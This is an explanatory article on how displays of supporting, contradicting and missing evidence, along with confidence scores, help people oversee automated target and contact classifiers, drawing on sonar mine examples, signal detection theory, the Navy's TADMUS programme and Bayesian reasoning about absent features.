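# Showing missing evidence and classifier confidence to people who oversee automated target and contact classification

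## The operator, the classifier and the measures of oversight

A contact is an object that a sensor has detected but nobody has yet identified. In automated contact classification, software called a classifier assigns each contact to one of a set of classes. Navies use classifiers to tell mines from rocks in sonar images of the seabed, and similar software labels aircraft on radar or vehicles in camera footage. In systems with human oversight, an operator accepts or rejects the label before anyone acts on it.

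The operator is there to catch the classifier's mistakes, and how well this works depends partly on what the screen shows. A bare display gives the label and a confidence score, a number or word for how likely the classifier rates its label to be right. An evidence display adds the features that support the label, those that contradict it and those that are missing. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use "transparency" to mean information that shows operators how an automated aid reached its advice, and they treat evidence displays as a form of it. It is unclear whether operators who see the evidence catch more of the machine's errors or merely agree with it more often.

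### One contact on two displays

In an invented but ordinary case, an unmanned survey vehicle runs ten metres above a sandy seabed and sends sound pulses out to the side. Something forty metres away returns a strong echo, which appears in the sonar image as a bright patch. The dark strip behind it is an acoustic shadow, where no sound reached the sand. Detection software flags the patch and its shadow as a contact because they differ from the sand around them, but it has not yet classified the contact.

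The next step is to measure the bright patch, which is 2 metres long, and the shadow, which is 2.1 metres long. By similar triangles, the ratio of the object's height to the shadow's length equals the ratio of the sonar's altitude to the horizontal distance from the sonar to the shadow's far end. The object's height is therefore 10 × 2.1 / 42.1, or about half a metre. A cylindrical mine could have those dimensions, but so could a length of pipe or a boulder.

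The classifier then scores each of its classes, for example mine 0.92, rock 0.05 and other debris 0.03, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. On the bare display, the operator sees "mine, 0.92" beside the sonar image. If the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match its results, about 92 of every 100 labels with that score are correct, but the operator cannot tell from the score alone whether it is. If the image is murky, the operator can either accept the score or disregard it.

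The evidence display carries the same label and score, with this list underneath:

| Expected feature of a cylindrical mine, seen side-on | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong echo from a hard surface | Observed | Echo far above the sand background |
| Length of 1.5 to 2.5 m | Observed | 2.0 m |
| Height of about 0.5 m | Observed | 0.5 m, from the shadow |
| Straight-edged shadow | Absent | Shadow clear, edge irregular |
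| Matching shape from a second direction | Not assessed | Vehicle made one pass |
| Magnetic signature | Not assessed | No magnetometer on board |

An expected feature is a named property that members of a class usually show under given viewing conditions. For example, a cylinder lying side-on to the sonar throws a straight-edged shadow, but the same cylinder seen end-on may not. A feature is "observed" if the software found it, "absent" if the software looked under adequate conditions and did not find it, and "not assessed" if the software did not check or could not. Missing evidence means features that are absent or not assessed. Combining these two categories on a screen would be a mistake, because the irregular shadow is a reason to doubt the label, while the lack of a magnetometer reading is not, though it may be a reason to get one.

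The strength of the shadow as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one class than under another. If boulders often cast irregular shadows and side-on mines rarely do, the shadow should count as strong evidence. An operator who sees the list can also send the vehicle back for a pass at right angles, which "mine, 0.92" alone gives no reason to do.

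A list can also separate contacts that a single score may not distinguish. An ambiguous contact, such as a half-buried lump with a faint echo, has weak evidence either way. A contradictory contact has strong evidence both ways, for example when its measurements fit a mine exactly but its shadow is clearly a boulder's. An abnormal contact fits no known class, but a classifier whose only choices are mine, rock and debris will still label it as one of them.

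### Two errors and how to count them

Accepting a correct label is a hit, and rejecting a wrong one is a correct rejection. The two possible errors are accepting a wrong label and rejecting a correct one. Accepting a correct "rock" label is a hit even though the object is not a mine. The consequences of an error depend on the label. Accepting a wrong "mine" label sends a disposal team to a boulder, whereas accepting a wrong "rock" label leaves a mine in the channel.

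Suppose that a classifier labels 100 contacts, 80 of them correctly, and that two operators review all 100.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted (hits), of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Correct labels rejected, of 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong labels rejected (correct rejections), of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong labels accepted, of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 86 | 80 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.65 | 1.68 |
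| Response bias (c) | −0.82 | 0 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. The model assumes that the operator finds some labels more convincing than others, finds correct labels more convincing on average than wrong ones, and accepts every label that is more convincing than some cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between how convincing correct and wrong labels are on average, in units of their spread. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cutoff. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means the operator leans towards accepting labels.

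Both numbers need only two proportions: H, the share of correct labels that the operator accepts, and F, the share of wrong labels that the operator accepts. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.645. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For operator A, H is 76/80 = 0.95 and F is 10/20 = 0.5. Their z-values are 1.645 and 0, so d′ is 1.645 and c is −½ × 1.645, or about −0.82. For operator B, H is 0.8 and F is 0.2. Their z-values are 0.84 and −0.84, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0.

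A and B therefore tell right labels from wrong ones almost equally well. B catches six more of the machine's errors but also rejects twelve more correct labels. Suppose that a new display turned A into B. A study that counted only errors caught would report a 60 per cent gain, from ten to sixteen, even though the display had not helped the operator judge which labels to doubt. An instruction to be more suspicious might have had the same effect. If the display had instead raised d′ to 2.5 with a neutral cutoff, the operator would accept about 72 of the correct labels and reject about 18 of the wrong ones, more than B in both cases.

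The percentage of correct decisions is no more reliable. Someone who accepted every label without looking would score 80%, the same as B gets after reviewing all 100.

Which of the two operators a navy should prefer depends on what the errors cost. At equal costs A is ahead, with 14 errors against 20. B pulls ahead once accepting a wrong label costs more than twice as much as rejecting a correct one. Signal detection theory also gives the best cutoff for each case. The operator should accept when what they see is sufficiently more probable under a correct label than under a wrong one, and "sufficiently" means a likelihood ratio above

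(share of wrong labels × cost of accepting one) / (share of correct labels × cost of rejecting one)

If the two errors are equally bad, this threshold is 20/80, or 0.25. Dividing its natural logarithm by d′ gives the corresponding bias, about −0.84. Operator A's bias is almost exactly this value, although A looks credulous in the table. B's neutral cutoff is best when accepting a wrong label is four times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

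Small samples also make d′ unreliable. With only 20 wrong labels, rejecting two more of them would raise operator A's d′ from 1.65 to 1.90. The gap of about 0.03 between A and B is noise, and much bigger gaps can easily arise by chance in experiments where the machine seldom errs.

### Leaning on the machine

Over-trust means accepting machine labels more often than their accuracy warrants. Operator A accepts 86 labels when only 80 are correct, but by the arithmetic above, an operator who wants the fewest total errors should accept about that many. A high acceptance rate therefore does not prove over-trust until someone has specified how serious each kind of error is.

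Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the machine's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. An operator who accepts "mine, 0.92" without studying the shadow shows this bias, even if the label is correct. The bias can also lead an operator to overlook a mine because the software did not flag it. An evidence display can help only with objects the software has labelled, since it lists no features for undetected ones.

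An operator's response bias also depends on how the aid is set. Designers usually set mine-detection aids to flag anything doubtful so that they miss few mines, which produces many false alarms. Knocton (2020), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, varied the number of false alarms in an underwater mine detection task. This shifted the response bias of participants who did not know the false alarm rate. Participants who knew the rate trusted the aid more and kept a steadier bias. Greater trust does not prove that decisions improved, but a steadier bias is worth having, and here knowing the false alarm rate was enough to produce it.

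An interviewee in Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI* described how a junior watchstander on an American aircraft carrier misread a software label. During exercises off Virginia, the watchstander reported a dangerous aircraft to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence. The officer nearly called the crew to battle stations, then realised from the operating area, the range and other intelligence that the aircraft could not be there. The software was set to label every track as the most dangerous thing it had not ruled out. The watchstander did not know this and took the label as an identification. A screen with most of the expected features marked "not assessed" would probably have shown that the software had not identified the aircraft.

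The officer also stopped trusting the watchstander and the whole section, and they needed almost half the deployment to win that trust back. The story is one of nine that Dorton and Harper collected from people in naval intelligence about gaining or losing trust in such tools. How well people could understand the tool mattered in eight of the nine, including all five in which they lost trust. Nine remembered episodes cannot show how often this happens, and they concern trust rather than success at catching errors.

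### Why oversight is asked for

The practical reason to have an operator is that people often have information the classifier lacks. The officer on the carrier had no better radar than the software but knew where the ship was. An adversary can try to deceive a classifier, and conditions at sea can drift from those in the training data. In these situations the machine may give a wrong label with a high score, and someone with other information has a chance to intervene.

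The other reason is responsibility. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants humans to keep control over the use of force and never to hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Under American military policy, defence personnel remain responsible for the AI they use. A person who must answer for a decision needs some grounds for it, and a display that shows only "mine, 0.92" gives few. This argument supports giving operators the evidence even before anyone has shown that it improves their decisions, though the argument would be weaker if the evidence made those decisions worse.

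In the United States, the governing text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires that weapon systems allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on system status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, so that operators can make informed decisions about engaging targets. Another clause calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. These clauses do not mention confidence scores or missing features, and a display could report the status of every subsystem without giving any reason for a label. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the survey vehicle in the sonar example.

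The latest version that public sources confirm took effect on 25 January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the most recent update in March 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* then ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which puts the deadline at 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and no replacement appears to have become public since.

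Practice may be changing faster than the directive. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements can both be true, but a person who monitors an action plays less part in forming the judgment behind it than a person who initiates it, and depends more on what the screen shows. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review of ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets, by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress. Officials on six projects had identified risks in operational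 use, and officials on three did not know whether there would be continuous monitoring after deployment. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in total.

Designers of operator displays also had no treaty on autonomous weapons to work to at the end of 2026. States have discussed these weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any one country can block a deal. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group may recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The states did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an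 Associated Press report, although 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

There is no public proof yet that an automated classification contributed to any misidentification in 2025 or 2026. The Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, but NDTV does not link a classifier to the strike. Naval writers still cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of a fatal misidentification.

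## A naval display of evidence for, against and unknown

The US Navy's work on evidence displays grew out of the USS Vincennes disaster. In July 1988 the cruiser was in a surface battle in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian Airbus airliner took off and flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The people who had to judge the aircraft worked in the combat information centre, where a warship's crew gathers sensor reports and directs its defence. They had three minutes and 40 seconds, according to Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*. Five of them, looking at separate displays, reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's data tapes later showed that it had been climbing. Their screens did not show past altitudes, so to tell whether an aircraft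 was climbing, they had to remember an earlier reading and subtract it from the current one. One official inquiry suggested that stress and fixation on the task had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

The commander of another American ship, USS Stark, had made the opposite mistake. He judged an approaching Iraqi jet to be no threat, and its missiles killed members of his crew. The Office of Naval Research responded to such incidents by setting up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, or TADMUS, which ran through the 1990s. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) is the main account of how well the display worked. It mistakenly dates the Vincennes shooting to 1986, but a 1997 programme paper has the correct date.

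The display was for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who defend the ship as a pair. Researchers first watched six pairs work through simulated scenarios on ordinary Navy screens. Each scenario lasted about 25 minutes and contained 11 to 14 contacts of interest among many others. In tests like these, officers confused contact 7003 with contact 7033 and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a contact for the whole scenario, regardless of later information. Others judged a contact by old intelligence or by what a similar contact had done.

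### Matching features and building stories

An officer can rarely tell from a single measurement whether an aircraft is a threat. With complete data, the officer would weigh about twelve variables. Altitude is a typical example. Hutchins and colleagues explain that officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more suspect, but many aircraft fly in between. A low-flying aircraft that slows down may be getting a better fix on its target, or it may be slowing for an innocent reason.

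To find out how officers cope with this, the programme drew on a study of 14 real incidents involving commanders of Aegis cruisers, the same type of ship as the Vincennes. The incidents contained 183 decisions, and 103 of these were assessments of what was happening. Morrison and colleagues report that 87% of the information transactions in these assessments involved feature matching and 12% involved story generation. Hutchins and colleagues, who count whole assessments instead of transactions, put story generation at 13%. On either count, officers matched features about seven times as often as they built stories.

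In feature matching, the officer compares the contact's speed, height, course and radar signals with those of contacts met before. If the match is good, the usual response comes to mind along with the identity. When data are missing or conflict, the officer instead uses story generation, looking for a chain of causes that would explain everything observed. The programme took this idea from research on how jurors make sense of a trial. If an approaching aircraft ignores radio warnings, for example, its pilot may be attacking, trying only to harass the ship, or flying without a radio that can receive them.

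The designers wanted to support both habits and leave the decisions with the officers. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe the system's modules as status displays, which present what is known about a situation, rather than command displays, which give an instruction without the reasons. They cite earlier research in which people with status displays understood the state of a system more accurately. An officer who sees only "engage" has to work out what situation would justify that instruction. With so much at stake, the officer would want to check the reasons anyway, and people who tried earlier versions of the system had asked for the raw data.

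Some modules mixed the two types. The response manager, a chart of preplanned actions, named each action and used a moving pointer to show whether the aircraft was at the right range for it. The bare sonar label in the earlier example, "mine, 0.92", fits neither type because it contains no instruction and no reasons.

### Basis for assessment

The system combined the sensor data into its own assessment of each contact. Hutchins and colleagues describe this assessment as a category, such as threat or non-threat, with no numerical confidence score. A module called "basis for assessment" showed the data behind each assessment.

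An officer selected a contact and then chose to explore the hypothesis that it was a potential threat, a non-threat or unknown. The module sorted the data into evidence for the hypothesis, evidence against it, and assumptions, which nobody had observed but the officer had to accept for the hypothesis to hold. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for instance, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon. The officer could try to test the assumption, perhaps by sending a friendly aircraft to look, or could choose another hypothesis and see how the same data fit it.

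The table below applies this scheme to an invented aircraft. The real module presented the hypotheses one at a time.

| | Hypothesis: threat | Hypothesis: non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | Flying towards the ship; no answer to radio warnings | Climbing; inside a civil air corridor |
| Counter-evidence | Climbing; inside a civil air corridor | Flying towards the ship; no answer to radio warnings |
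| Unknown | Type of radar on board | Type of radar on board |
| Assumptions | It carries a weapon; it is using the corridor as cover | Its crew cannot hear the warnings; its route happens to pass over the ship |

The facts are the same under both hypotheses and only the assumptions differ, because in story generation each story has to account for all the data, including data that count against it. An officer comparing the two can ask which set of assumptions is harder to believe and which assumptions someone could check in the next minute.

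Accounts differ on how the module handled unknowns. Hutchins and colleagues mention three lists, for supporting evidence, counter-evidence and assumptions, and add that the officer would become explicitly aware of absent data. Morrison and colleagues write that the module also presented unknown information. Neither account distinguishes a radar signal that the ship listened for and did not hear from one that nobody listened for. In the terms used for the sonar contact, "unknown" could cover both "absent" and "not assessed".

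The designers hoped that the module would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. People who assess a situation tend to form a few hypotheses from early data and have trouble adding others, even when later data contradict the first ones. A list that always includes the counter-evidence makes it harder to decide from only part of the data. Earlier work by Tolcott and Marvin gave this hope some support, since it found less confirmation bias among Army intelligence analysts when displays made the uncertainty about enemy positions explicit. But an officer who was sure that an aircraft was hostile could open the threat hypothesis and never look at the alternative. The list would then help only if the officer read the counter-evidence on it.

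### Comparison to normal values

Another module, "comparison to normal values", supported feature matching. The system stored typical ranges for threats and non-threats and compared the selected contact with them on eight parameters. For each parameter, a coloured chip showed whether the contact's value was a fit, a misfit or unknown.

Moving the cursor over a chip showed the value behind it. In an example from Hutchins and colleagues, the chip for radar emissions opened a note that the aircraft's radar was a Cyrano IV, which is associated with the F-1, and that the threat was an Exocet, the type of missile that hit the Stark. Without the module, the officer would have had to ask the electronic warfare operator for this information, and often had no time to do so in a busy scenario.

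This is close to the list of expected features in the sonar example. A fit corresponds to an observed feature, and an unknown corresponds to a feature that is not assessed. A misfit differs slightly from an absent feature, because the sensor measured a value, but it fell outside the range for the class.

The chips also didn't show how close a value was to the edge of the range for a threat. If that range ended at 10,000 feet, an aircraft at 9,900 feet would get the same chip as one at 2,000 feet, while one at 10,100 feet would count as a misfit. An officer who sees eight chips in a row may also be tempted to count them as if each parameter mattered equally, even though the radar of a missile-carrying jet is much stronger evidence of a threat than an unremarkable speed.

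### Eight teams with and without the system

Morrison and colleagues tested the whole system with eight expert Navy teams in a simulated combat information centre. Each team did two scenarios with its current displays alone and two with the new system added, for 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many contacts in a short time, many of them highly ambiguous.

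| Measure | Result with the system |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts named, early and midway through the scenario | Significantly more (p < .05) |
| Critical contacts named, late in the scenario | About the same |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more likely (p < .05) |
| Warning contacts or illuminating them with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer (p < .05) |
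| Share of talk that concerned critical contacts | Slightly higher, not significant |

The researchers scored the first two measures by stopping at set times to ask each team which contacts mattered most, then comparing the answers with those of five independent experts. By the end of a scenario, the important contacts may have been obvious on any screen. The lack of a difference in warnings is hard to interpret, because some of the experts argued that warning or illuminating an aircraft is provocative and that a commander with a clear picture may rightly hold back.

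About a fifth of all communications were meant to clarify something. With the system, a smaller share of these concerned speed and altitude, electronic signals, or the identity and relative position of contacts, all of which the system displayed. The share about locating a contact on the map, which the tested version was not linked to, did not change. This pattern is good evidence that officers took information from the screen. They also rated the system 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use.

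Better awareness of the situation is a real benefit, but the test did not count the errors that an evidence display is supposed to prevent. Morrison and colleagues do not report how often the system's assessment was wrong, or how often officers rejected a wrong assessment, so readers cannot calculate hits, correct rejections or sensitivity. They credit the system with lower workload and greater confidence, but they report no direct measurement of either.

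Other parts of the screen are also likely explanations for the significant results. The system listed contacts in order of priority, which could help a team name the critical ones early. The response manager prompted officers to take defensive actions on time. Either module might have produced its result even if nobody had read any of the evidence.

The researchers acknowledged that limited resources had kept them from measuring the contribution of any single module. Morrison, Marshall and colleagues (1997) explain in *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments* why more money would have solved only part of the problem. If a researcher removes a module, the officer needs another source for its information, and the quality of that substitute affects the result. Removing modules also breaks up a display whose parts are meant to work together, and experts are good at compensating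 for what is missing. Testing every combination of the six modules would have taken 64 versions.

### What the officers looked at

Once a minute during the test, observers noted whether the officers were attending to the new system, and on average the officers were doing so in 66% of the samples. Officers in both roles mostly used the upper half of the screen, which held a summary of the contact's data, a plot of its past movements and the response manager. Commanding officers used the system somewhat more than tactical action officers, mainly to follow a contact's behaviour, track responses and see which contacts had priority. Tactical action officers spent more of their time on the system looking at numbers and sensor data. The 66% figure covers attention to the whole system, not specifically to the two evidence modules, which were in the less-used lower half of the screen.

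Officers nevertheless rated the basis for assessment as a substantial help when the data were ambiguous or conflicting and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral craft. This fits the task analysis, in which story generation was uncommon and occurred in difficult cases. These ratings were opinions, and the test did not establish that the module prevented any such attack.

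The comparison module did worse. Officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it from the second version. This is surprising because the module supported feature matching, by far the more common strategy. Morrison and colleagues give no reason, but the plot of past movements may have made the module redundant, since an officer could recognise an attack run from the shape of a flight path without reading eight chips. Hutchins and colleagues report that officers liked having the parameter values at hand, which suggests that the values were more useful than the indication of fit or misfit.

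In the more detailed eye-tracking study, the researchers showed officers still images of the first version and asked about particular contacts, repeating each type of question five times. They had analysed the answers of only one tactical action officer when they published. The table gives the number of trials, out of five, in which this officer looked at each part of the screen.

| Part of the screen | "What priority would you assign?" | "Why might you be wrong?" |
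|---|---|---|
| Summary of the contact's data | 5 | 2 |
| Past movements, by range and altitude | 5 | 4 |
| Past movements, by range and bearing | 4 | 5 |
| Response manager | 3 | 5 |
| Basis for assessment | 1 | 5 |
| Comparison to normal values | 1 | 3 |
| Priority list | 4 | 5 |
| Alerts list | 2 | 4 |

The officer consulted the evidence every time when asked to doubt an assessment, but only once in five trials when asked to set a priority. The officer also searched most of the rest of the screen for reasons to doubt, including parts experts had expected to matter little. Morrison and colleagues concluded that the design might not support critical thinking as well as it could. Five trials with one person cannot settle that, but they raise the possibility that officers seldom open an evidence list unless something prompts them to question the label.

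Training is one way to supply the prompt. The programme's last experiment was to combine the display with training in decision making and teamwork. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes the plan. Eight six-person teams would have both the display and the training, eight control teams would have neither, and everyone would fill in a workload questionnaire. A difference between those groups could have come from the training alone. Five other teams had used the display without the training in 1998, but mainly to refine the procedure. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues acknowledged in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998) that much remained to be learned about designing such systems and training people to use them.

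### Rival icons with their assumptions

The second version kept the basis for assessment, and the Navy remained interested in such displays. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher later studied how Navy personnel assess air threats and proposed guidelines for displaying the assessment. Outside the programme, Siegel and Lindeman (2006) of the defence company Northrop Grumman designed a scheme with some of the same elements. Their patent application, *System and method for graphically representing uncertainty in an assisted decision-making system*, filed in 2005, proposed putting the rival classifications on the map itself.

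In their design, each object on the map has at least two icons, one for each class it might belong to. A small bar beside the icon, or the strength of its colour, shows the classifier's confidence in that class. Selecting an icon brings up the assumptions behind its score, as a text list or as a diagram that links evidence to conclusions. In one version, the user can change a belief in the diagram and the software recalculates the score. An officer who knew that an assumption was false could correct it and see how much the score depended on it. The map can also mark areas with no reliable information, so that users do not assume an empty area is safe.

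Siegel and Lindeman use the example of a controlled fire near a building to argue for showing several classes. In the most likely forecast, at 40%, a moderate wind from the southwest would keep the building safe. Three other forecasts have stronger winds, with a trend towards the northwest, and each would endanger the building. A screen with only the most likely forecast would make the fire look safe, although the chance of danger is 60%. The same could happen with a contact that scores 0.40 as a fishing boat and 0.20 as each of three types of attack craft. The top label would be "fishing boat" even though the contact was more likely to be hostile.

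Unlike the TADMUS modules, this design shows a confidence score and displays the rival classes without the officer having to ask for them. This puts more on the screen, so Siegel and Lindeman include a tool that lets the user hide classes below a chosen confidence or keep only the top one. On the fire display, a 40% threshold would hide the three dangerous forecasts again.

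## What a missing feature says about a contact

A list of missing features still leaves the operator to judge how much each one should lower confidence in the label. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a figure. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To keep the earlier sonar example simple, we assume the contact can only be a mine or a rock. Similar contacts in this area include one mine for every four rocks, so the odds of a mine start at 1:4. The software finds two features expected of a mine. The first is six times as probable with a mine as with a rock, and the second is eight times as probable. The odds become 1/4 × 6 × 8 = 12, or 12:1, which is a probability of 12/13, or about 0.92.

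The software then looks for a regular, straight-edged shadow and does not find one. The likelihood ratio of that failure is

(1 − probability of finding it if mine) / (1 − probability of finding it if rock)

Both probabilities depend on the view. In a good view, the software might find such a shadow for 90% of mines and 20% of rocks. In a poor view, it might find one for only 30% of mines and 15% of rocks.

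| Straight-edged shadow | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a mine | Probability of a mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not found, good view | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 1.5:1 | 0.60 |
| Not found, poor view | 0.7 / 0.85 = 0.82 | 9.9:1 | 0.91 |
| Not assessed | 1 | 12:1 | 0.92 |
| Found, good view | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 54:1 | 0.98 |

A screen could print "shadow not found" for either of the first two rows, but the message is a serious reason to doubt the label only in the good view. In the poor view, the software misses the shadow on 70% of mines, so the message means little.

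The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" cannot be literally true, and that absence is typically just weak evidence. This follows from the formula. If a feature is easier to find on mines than on rocks, failing to find it is less probable with a mine, so the odds of a mine must fall at least slightly. Some military software already counts such failures. Dezzy, a Swedish decision aid for anti-submarine intelligence, includes sensors that did not fire among its "negative evidence", according to *Beslutstödssystemet Dezzy*.

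When a detection rate is high, a small error in it greatly changes the ratio for a missing feature. If the software finds the shadow on 18 of 20 test mines, the rate is 0.9. Finding one more shadow would raise the rate to 0.95 and halve the ratio to 0.0625. The odds would fall to 0.75:1, and the label would change to rock. A designer needs many test mines, in conditions like those of the survey, before showing the ratio to an operator.

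Ratios are hard to multiply in one's head, so statisticians often take the logarithm of the ratio and call it the weight of evidence. With logarithms to base 2, a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them. The contact starts at −2, gains 2.6 and 3 from the two features found, and loses 3 for the shadow missing in a good view. The total is 0.6, or odds of 1.5:1. The weights make it easy to see that the missing shadow cancels the stronger of the two features found. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) recounts a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that weight of evidence is the only measure, apart from a change of units, that depends only on the two likelihoods, gives the new probability when combined with the old one, and adds up across pieces of evidence.

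Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, used these weights to explain classifier predictions. They showed the starting odds separately from the evidence because people, including experts, tend to neglect base rates. Most of the ten machine learning practitioners they interviewed used the tool successfully, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability. Since some people who build classifiers find this idea hard, sonar operators will probably need training in it.

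### Observed, absent and not assessed

An observed feature multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities of finding it, and an absent feature multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities of failing to find it. These two ratios can differ greatly in strength, as three invented features show:

| Feature | Found on mines | Found on rocks | Ratio if observed | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
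| Straight-edged shadow | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Lifting lug | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 |
| Hard echo | 0.99 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.03 |

A lifting lug almost proves that a contact is man-made, but the sonar seldom picks one out, so its absence hardly matters. A hard echo is weak evidence of a mine because most rocks give one too, but a contact without one is very unlikely to be a mine. A display that shows only a tick or a cross for each feature would hide how much each tick or cross matters.

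An unassessed feature also has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the feature would go unassessed if the contact were a mine, divided by the probability that it would if the contact were a rock. If the survey vehicle has no magnetometer, both probabilities are 1 for a magnetic feature, so the odds do not change.

The designer has to decide how good the view must be before a missing feature is marked "absent" rather than "not assessed." One sensible rule is to mark a feature "not assessed: poor view" when the ratio for not finding it is close to 1. The operator loses little, since probabilities of 0.92 and 0.91 call for the same decision. But five independent features, each missing in a poor view with a ratio of 0.82, would together lower the odds from 12:1 to about 4.5:1, a probability of 0.82. The software should therefore keep counting them even if the screen does not mark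 them absent.

Suppose instead that the display has a single state, "missing", and that the software fails to assess the shadow on half of all contacts, mines and rocks alike. When it does assess the shadow, it has a good view. The shadow is then missing for 0.55 of mines (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) and 0.9 of rocks (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). The ratio is 0.61, which gives our contact a 0.88 probability of being a mine. The right figure is 0.60 if the software assessed the shadow and 0.92 if it did not. The merged score would pass a calibration test, because 0.88 is correct on average for such contacts, but it would not separate doubtful labels from sound ones. An operator could reject correct labels by treating every missing feature as a reason for doubt, or accept wrong ones by ignoring them all. The "unknown" entries in the Navy's TADMUS display carried the same risk.

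A cruder mistake is to fill the gap with an average value, as if a sensor had reported it. Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues tested this in *Missing Value Uncertainty* by dividing images into 16 squares, each standing for a sensor, and blanking squares at random. One classifier's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 99.5% on complete images to 58.7% when averages filled the blanks. Another classifier received an extra layer of data marking which squares were blank, so that it could distinguish a missing value from a true zero. Its accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 96.9%. But it had also been trained on images with blanks, so the marking may not explain all of the improvement.

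### When the reason for a gap matters

The likelihood ratio for an unassessed feature is 1 only if the reason for not assessing it is unrelated to the contact's class. For example, an aircraft that jams a ship's radar may prevent the ship from assessing its speed. Because airliners do not carry jammers, "speed: not assessed" would in this case be strong evidence of a military aircraft.

Hospital records show how large the effect can be. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Sicker patients, in class 4 of a standard scale of ill health, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest, in class 1. Doctors order tests for people who look ill, so a record with few results is a sign of good health.

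An evidence display can deal with this by giving the reason for each gap, as the third column of the sonar list did, and by counting that reason as evidence when it bears on the contact's class. The same evidence should be counted only once. If a crew skips the second pass because the first image looked like a rock, the image has already lowered the odds, so the skipped pass should not lower them again.

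Designers often won't know in advance why readings will go missing. Burnett and colleagues used maps from the video game *StarCraft* to test how a classifier performs when the pattern of missing data differs from the one it was trained on. They trained one classifier with blanks in random places, one with blanks mostly over areas that contained units, and one with blanks mostly over empty areas. They tested all three on maps whose blanks mostly covered units. The classifier trained on that pattern was right 76.2% of the time, the one trained on random blanks 75.1%, and the one trained on the opposite pattern 71.4%. Assuming random blanks seems safer when the true pattern is unknown.

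Concealment is the hardest case, because an enemy chooses which features go missing. Even then, a lack of evidence doesn't prove that the enemy is hiding well. Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, made this mistake in 1942, when he took the absence of sabotage on the west coast as a sign that saboteurs were biding their time. Saboteurs might well wait, but as an essay on Read the Sequences points out, an absence of sabotage is still more probable if there are no saboteurs.

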